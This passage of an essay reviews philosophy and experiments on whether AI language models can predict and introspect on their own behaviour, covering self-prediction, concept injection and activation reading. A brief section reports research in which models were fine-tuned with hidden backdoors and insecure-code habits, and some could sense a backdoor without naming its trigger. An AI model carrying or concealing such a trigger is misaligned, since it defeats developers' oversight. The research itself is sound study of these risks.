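Only a contrary person, who always does the opposite of what is predicted, makes both predictions false. MacKay could reply that you would not be wrong to reject a prediction if rejecting it would make it false. This is a good reply for someone who does what she reads she will do, but not for someone who will have porridge regardless of the prediction.

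We can find out which row applies to a language model without reading its weights, by running it twice, once with each prediction in its context. If the model runs the tests itself and reads the results, its context then contains a record of the tests that was absent from the context in both tests. The software around the model can avoid this by running the tests separately and inserting only the finished prediction. It can also save the prediction to a log that the answering instance never sees, which makes the predictor a silent observer with the same weights.

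### Deciding and forecasting

Some philosophers think that predicting your own choice conflicts with making it. Isaac Levi held that a person deciding between several options cannot coherently assign probabilities to choosing them. Roughly, if she is certain that she will choose the best option and can tell which one it is, she must also be certain that she will not choose the others. The others are then no longer real options for her, so she has nothing left to decide.

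Richard Moran emphasised that we can answer questions about ourselves either by making a decision or by examining evidence. If a friend asks whether you will come to her party, you normally answer by deciding whether to go rather than by studying your past attendance. Moran discussed Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his resolution only as evidence about what he will do, he may well find it weak evidence, but he has also stopped treating the matter as his to decide. MacKay similarly called a prediction of a voluntary action "merely an invitation to choose how to act".

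People forecast their own choices, and this is often useful. A former smoker who thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of smoking at a party may decide to stay at home. This is compatible with Levi's claim, which concerns only the options she is deciding between now, namely whether to go, and not the later choice about smoking.

Weight access could give an AI system much better evidence about what it will do, but not direct evidence about what it ought to do. If a model choosing a chess move learns that a copy of it castles in this position, that is evidence for castling only if the model has reason to think the copy plays well. The prediction can still be useful, since a model that discovers it gives away passwords in Latin can ask its developer for a filter.

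### The five-and-ten problem

Knowing what you will do can also interfere with comparing your options. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 or a $10 bill and cares only about money. One standard way to evaluate an action is to calculate the probability of each outcome given that action, which means dividing by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero, so the probabilities of the outcomes given that action are undefined.

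An agent that uses proofs can do worse. Suppose it has its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. This agent can take the $5 even though the $10 is obviously better. To see why, let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

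1. Suppose P has a proof. If the search is long enough, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
3. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if P has a proof, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.
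5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent's reasoning is logically valid. If it takes the $10, it gets nothing, but this is true only because it never takes the $10. Thinking for longer does not help, and the agent never learns otherwise from experience because it never tries the $10. Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. If it instead acted on the first proof it found about its options, the result would depend on the order of the search.

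The problem can arise only because the agent has access to its own code. It needs the code in step 1 to prove what it would do if P had a proof.

The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating what would happen if each possible action replaced their output. If the $10 bill has a value of 1 and the $5 bill has a value of 0.5, the agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Since this is above 0.5, the oracle answers yes, and the agent takes the $10. The agent doesn't need to predict its action beforehand, because the oracle's answer is the action.

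For this to work, someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the agent's output. This is easy when the agent is choosing between two bills. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the world also contains a copy of the agent, it is unclear whether the agent should reason as if it were choosing for the copy too. The same question would arise for instances of one model that run on the same weights.

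### What a system can still predict

Even a contrarian can't defeat every prediction. Scriven noted that we can always predict that she will choose one of the available options, and that when there are many, we can be fairly confident she won't choose a particular one. If two observers announce different letters to a model that can answer only A or B, one of them will be right. The model told to contradict its own prediction can also truthfully announce that its answer will be a single letter, because the instruction doesn't require it to defy that prediction.

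A system can also predict its answers to other prompts. If it runs a copy on "What is the capital of Australia?" in a separate conversation, its prediction cannot affect the copy's answer. It can also predict broad regularities in its behaviour, such as "I refuse about 2 per cent of medical questions". By Rice's theorem, no method can establish such facts for every program, but a system can estimate its own refusal rate from a sample of runs, and experiments can measure how well models predict their answers without first running a copy.

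Ismael remarks that predictions have a negligible effect on the tides but a large effect on people who care what we expect of them. A published refusal rate could begin to affect the model it describes if the developer adds "you refuse 2 per cent of medical questions" to the model's standing instructions. The figure would then be part of the input to every conversation, and the refusal rate may change, so it would have to be measured again.

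## What experiments show about models' knowledge of themselves

To test whether a model can predict its own answers, researchers ask it what it would say to a question, put the question to it in a separate conversation, and compare the prediction with the answer. Finding out how the model arrived at a correct prediction is much harder. A model that correctly predicts it will refuse a medical question may have drawn on something inside itself, or it may just know that most AI systems refuse such questions.

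### Three routes to self-knowledge

A system can learn about itself in at least three ways:

- **Observation:** It reads its own earlier outputs, or runs a copy of itself and looks at the results. Anyone else with the same outputs could draw the same conclusions.
- **Internal access:** While a network processes a text, it computes activations that never appear in the text. A report can depend on them directly, without the model first writing anything down.
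- **Analysis:** The system uses tools to extract its weights or activations, and studies them as it would study any other data.

A model's correct report about itself need not involve introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may describe itself as a transformer only because its developers trained it to. The description is accurate, but it would be the same if the model's internals were different.

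Philosophers call the special way we know our own minds *privileged access*. For example, you know that you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to judge from your face or your words (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026, *In-Context Neurofeedback*). Nothing in a neural network is private in quite this way, because anyone with the weights and the input can compute every activation. Researchers therefore define privileged access for models by limiting what the outside observer gets. Under Aoki and colleagues' strict definition, a model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode that quantity and an observer who sees only the model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably work it out. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) instead allow the observer any method that takes no more computation than the model's own.

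Song's group showed why a model's reports about itself should be compared with those of another model that reads the same text. Two other researchers had found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. But the reports followed the style of the sentence. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and when the prompt asked for a "factual" one, it generally reported a low temperature. A different model that read the same text judged the temperature just as well, so the reports came from observing the text.

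### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to answer questions about what they would do, such as whether their response to a given prompt would favour the short-term or the long-term option. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model could, so it apparently used information that was not in the records. It also kept predicting itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. The method worked on simple questions but not on more complex ones.

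The first model may have had an advantage because the outsider was trained differently and had to learn the first model's habits from a limited number of records. Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) therefore used a nearly identical model as the outsider. They tested 21 openly available models on grammar and word prediction. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, so they compared these probabilities with the model's answers to questions about the sentences, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. If the model had privileged access to itself, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched its near-twin's. They found no such advantage.

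These results are compatible. Binder's group trained its models to predict themselves, whereas Song's group tested models without such training, on different subjects and against more closely related models. Even Binder's result does not require a model to inspect itself. The question "What would you answer to this prompt?" contains the prompt, so the network may already compute much of its answer as it processes the question. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the result is consistent with a model simulating its answer in this way, as Binder's group had acknowledged.

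*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested self-prediction without fine-tuning. Its benchmark has 796 problems, and the models could not write out any reasoning, so they could not try out an answer first. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word among the first ten of its answer. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60 per cent. In another, a model read one of its own answers and picked which of five versions of a question had produced it. The models scored between 36 and 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models hadn't been trained on the target's behaviour, so this is a weaker test of privileged access than Binder's.

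In another task, Naphade and colleagues had the model reason at length about an ethical dilemma several times and recorded how often it chose each option. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its reasoned choices more closely than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas did. They conclude that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour.

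Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a simpler explanation. When they asked for a prediction, the network spread its attention more evenly over the text, and they conjecture that this led to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. A model that considers a dilemma more carefully will probably come closer to its considered choice, even if it knows nothing about itself. People often answer questions about themselves this way too, for example by thinking about the weather when somebody asks whether they believe it will rain.

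### Describing tendencies acquired in training

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as making risky economic decisions or writing insecure code. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could often describe it when asked about themselves with no examples in the context. For example, a model that had learned to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

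The models had no outputs to read, so their self-descriptions did not come from observation in the ordinary sense. It is less clear that the models introspected. Training a model to make risky choices may also make it more likely to call itself a risk-taker, in which case one change to the weights causes both the behaviour and the description. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that a later study of the mechanism found that a single direction in the activations could capture the effect, which is some evidence for this explanation.

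Betley's group also trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but they could not state the trigger when asked directly. A model that gives away passwords when prompted in Latin might report that it has a hidden behaviour but be unable to tell its developer that Latin triggers it.

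To rule out the possibility that a model was guessing its tendency from general knowledge, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh the features of a choice according to randomly generated numbers, which the models then reported accurately. In a similar small-scale experiment, Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words that no outsider could guess from the questions. Afterwards the model was better at saying what its first or second word would be, though they had never trained it to make such predictions. But Plunkett's group noted that models may make such reports from knowledge that training has stored in their weights, without monitoring a decision as it happens.

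### Detecting an injected concept

If a report depends on internal access, changing the activations should change the report. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this on nine of the company's Claude models:

1. He recorded a model's activations when it read "Tell me about dust", for example, and subtracted its average activations for other words. This gave him a list of numbers that represents the concept of dust.
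2. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in some trials. He then asked whether it detected one, and what it was about.
3. In the injection trials, software added the numbers for the concept to the activations in one layer.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought *before* mentioning the concept, then named it correctly and wrote coherently. The order matters because a model that had already started writing about dust, for example, could infer the injection by observing its own text.

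At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the regular Claude models claimed to detect one, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate of false claims is below about 3 per cent. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals made many false claims. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants did no better than chance, so that training seems to matter a great deal.

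When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" into one model, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. In another variant, he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections. Opus 4.1 answered yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injection and 20 per cent without one, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested it had recognised the concept.

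Lindsey also tested whether models use internal access without being asked to introspect. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. If he added the numbers for "bread" to the model's activations before that reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the activations. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most clearly.

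Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the trials without one, but there were only 30 and 50 such trials, respectively. When a concept was injected, Qwen detected something in up to 54 per cent of its usable answers, depending on the layer, but named the concept in at most 14 per cent. The corresponding figures for Llama were 32 and 13 per cent.

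The wrong guesses were rarely related to the injected concept. Three quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its answer, it named the concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't identify what it is, and that they name the concept correctly mostly because the injection pushes them to talk about it. Lindsey's scoring could not show this because he counted a detection only if the model also named the concept.

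Lederman and Mahowald also used stricter controls than Lindsey, who had checked that injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer is clearly no. They asked questions more like the real one, such as whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At many layers, Qwen answered yes to this as often as it reported an injection into itself. Even at one of the better layers, it answered yes in 29 per cent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injections into itself more often than it answered yes to any of these questions, so the effect at the better layers probably isn't only a tendency to agree.

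Singh and colleagues tested whether a model that reports altered activations has detected the alteration itself or only that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations unaltered but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections. When the models could also answer that they had been manipulated through the prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

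Lindsey had found that Claude models *can* distinguish injected concepts from text. When he injected a concept while a model was reading an unrelated sentence, the model could often name the concept and still copy out the sentence. But copying a sentence is easier than judging where something odd came from. Singh and colleagues also could not test the Claude models, because outsiders cannot access their activations.

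They also argue that even a perfect score would not demonstrate introspection in a strong sense. A programmer could add a rule to a network that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The rule could detect injections reliably, and it would have privileged access to what it detects, but it would not represent the network's state *as* a state of its own. They think that determining whether a model does represent its states this way requires evidence about its mechanism as well as its answers. The distinction may not matter for many practical purposes, since a developer who wants a warning of tampering could use the simple rule.

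### Reading and controlling activations

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict labels derived from their own activations. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and labelled each one according to the activations it produced. The model was then given labelled examples in a new context and asked to label further sentences. Its accuracy was well above chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

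Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the labels at least as well as the model could, using only the network's initial representation of the words, before any layer had processed them. Labels that depend on activations may still be predictable from the text. In one of Ji-An's settings, for instance, the label largely tracked whether the sentence described something wrong. Singh and colleagues removed this link by shuffling the ethical labels before training the classifier that defined the direction in the activations. The new labels still came from the model's activations, but the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it could get by always giving the more common label.

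They ran a similar check on a study in which prompts contradicted a model's knowledge, for example by giving evidence that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to predict how strongly it held each belief. A classifier that saw only the two names, not the evidence, matched or beat the model's published results in all four comparisons. For Gemma 3 27B's belief in the correct answer, the classifier scored 57 per cent and the model 48.

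Ji-An's group had also reported that models can *control* their activations. In one version of the experiment, a model saw the labelled examples and had to write a sentence that fit a given label. If the label tracked kindness, the model could succeed by writing about kindness, since such text produces the matching activations.

Aoki and colleagues removed this option by making the model output the same sentence on every turn. Their design copies neurofeedback, in which a person learns to change their own brain activity by watching a score. After each turn, a classifier computed a score from 0 to 100 from the model's activations, and the model's only instruction was to maximise it. They didn't tell the model what the score measured, such as how positive the sentence seemed. After 50 turns, they compared models that received higher scores for positive activations with models that received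 higher scores for negative ones.

One study tested four open models on three kinds of sentence and at five depths in the network, measuring both the activations and the model's own description of the sentence. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, but all the effects were small. More than half of the 45 came from sentences about sentiment, where the activations at the middle layer became more positive even when the scores were random. The model also reads the scores as text, so a run of high ones might make the next sentence seem more positive without any attempt at control.

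Lindsey reported more success at control, but in his experiment the prompt named the target. For example, he asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about aquariums, and found that their activations represented aquariums. When he told them not to think about aquariums, the representation was weaker, though still stronger than usual. So models can follow an instruction to represent a particular concept, whereas Aoki's models had to discover what to change by trial and error. The four models in Aoki's experiment were also probably much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1, and Aoki and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out stronger control in more capable models.

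### Training models to describe their own internals

A model may report its activations poorly because ordinary training gives it no practice. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave models this practice, taking the correct answers from interpretability tools and experiments. Their models learned to do three things:

- Describe what text activates a given feature. A good description of a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" would be "city names".
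- Predict the effect of replacing some activations. If we run the model on "Paris is the capital of", but insert activations from "Rome is the capital of", will it still answer "France"?
- Predict the effect of a hint. If a multiple-choice question comes with "Hint: B", will the model's answer change when we remove the hint?

In the experiment with hints, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict Qwen's behaviour. Qwen was exactly right in 83 per cent of cases and Llama in 58 per cent. Without this training, Qwen was exactly right in 9 per cent. In the experiment with replaced activations, trained Qwen was exactly right in 64 per cent of cases, trained Llama in 54 per cent and untrained Qwen in 5 per cent.

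The feature descriptions give more evidence about where the advantage comes from. Every model in this table had to explain Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model scored, out of 100, how well the descriptions of features matched the reference labels. The last column shows how well descriptions of whole activations, a kind of input not used in training, predicted where in a text those activations would be strong (a correlation, times 100).

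| Explainer | Descriptions of features | Descriptions of whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier release | 77 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after learning to convert the activations | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| No model, only the label of the most similar known feature | 59 | 39 |

Llama 3.1 8B did better than larger or unrelated models, but no better than an earlier release of itself. This fits Song's suspicion about similarity, as does Li and colleagues' finding that models explained the target better when their activations were more similar to its own. An unrelated model receives numbers in an unfamiliar format, and even the 70B model improved greatly when the researchers first taught it to convert them. The unfamiliar format cannot explain the result on hints, because the models received only text in that experiment.

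The models in Li and colleagues' experiment did not quite explain themselves. The researchers kept a frozen copy of the original model as the target, so after training, the explainer was a slightly different network from the one it explained. When a question concerned activations, they also extracted the activations and included them in the explainer's input, which is closer to analyzing supplied data than to having internal access.

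Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, leave the model unchanged and train only an adapter, a small function that converts an extracted activation into a form the model can read as input. One of their simpler adapters for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,097 parameters. For activations from prompts about Wikipedia topics, a larger adapter let the model identify the exact topic 94 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent without training. On a different set of activations, about 85 per cent of the improvement came from a constant that the adapter adds to every input. The constant can't carry information about a particular activation, so it probably sets the kind of description the model gives, while the activation supplies the content.

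Pepper and colleagues then applied the method to reasoning that the model does not write down. Llama 3.1 8B correctly completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without mentioning Plato. For 91 per cent of 500 prompts like this, at least one of the model's descriptions of its own activations named the missing link, compared with 56 per cent without the adapter. But they generated ten descriptions for every layer and token, or thousands per prompt, so the 91 per cent is less impressive than it seems. Even among prompts where both methods succeeded, only about 4 per cent of the descriptions named the link, so an auditor who did not already know that the link was Plato would have to pick him out from the other suggestions. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations found the link for 86 per cent of prompts, so the model had only a small advantage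 in interpreting itself.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report on their internals without anyone first extracting the activations. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. In many current models, each layer contains dozens or hundreds of subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. These routing choices are the analogue of limb positions. A typical question was which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation. Such a question has a definite answer that never appears in the text.

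Because training changes the weights and therefore the routing, Geiping recomputed the correct answers at every step. He also counted questions less if a model could answer them from a table of which expert usually handles which word. His main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, learned to report the routing, the next words to which it had assigned high probability, and several other quantities, but not what share of the total weight the leading expert had received.

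Two of Geiping's tests bear on whether the model reads its routing or infers it from the text. When a server processes several conversations together, small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen, even though the text is the same. In these cases the trained model named one of the two experts, but its choice between them was no better than a guess. Geiping also changed the routing artificially, and the model identified some of these changes better than chance. It failed when he replaced the top expert with a random one. This looks like the cleanest test of internal access because the text gives no clue to a random replacement, but the replacement also disrupts the network's calculation, and a model might fail for that reason alone.

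Training had few side effects. It left the models' general abilities largely unchanged and made them less likely to claim human attributes, such as having a head.

### A model's own weights

No published experiment appears to have given a language model its own complete weights to study. In one of the nearest cases, Goel's group trained models to describe changes that fine-tuning had made to their weights, but these models did not read the weights as numbers. In another, a team had GPT-6 Astra inspect and edit the weights of other, much smaller networks. Naphade and colleagues define a kind of introspection that concerns a model's parameters rather than its behaviour, but they did not test it because they lacked the computing power.

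It is an open question whether a model would analyse its own weights better than another model's. An outsider using ordinary tools would get the same numbers as the model itself. The advantage of similarity that Li and colleagues found applied to activations, which a model can process directly once someone inserts them at its input. Ordinary training gives a network no practice at processing its own weights as input.

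### Experiments and limits in principle

Gödel's theorems do not cause the failures in these experiments. Nothing in logic prevents a network from detecting an injected concept in more than 20 per cent of trials, and training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on hints from 9 to 83 per cent. Singh and colleagues think models could probably learn to tell an injection from a misleading prompt.

The successes also don't break any limit set by the theorems. The theorems restrict what a system can prove or know about *all* of its own assertions, while the experiments count correct answers to particular questions. A model that scores well on those questions can still be wrong about others.

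The experiments also avoid cases where a prediction changes its own outcome. Binder's models predicted answers they gave in separate conversations, and Li's models explained a frozen copy. Geiping requires that reporting a state not change it, and his questions concern tokens the network has already processed. Even when he asked about the routing behind an earlier answer about routing, that answer was already complete.

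A small change to his question could leave it with no correct answer. Suppose we ask, "Which expert will layer 17 rank highest when it processes the number you are about to write?" The layer would rank some expert highest for each number the model could write, but that might never be the expert the number names. If the layer had 64 experts and the top expert for each number were chosen at random, the chance that no answer is correct would be more than a third. If no answer is correct, even a model with perfect access to its weights and activations could not answer correctly.
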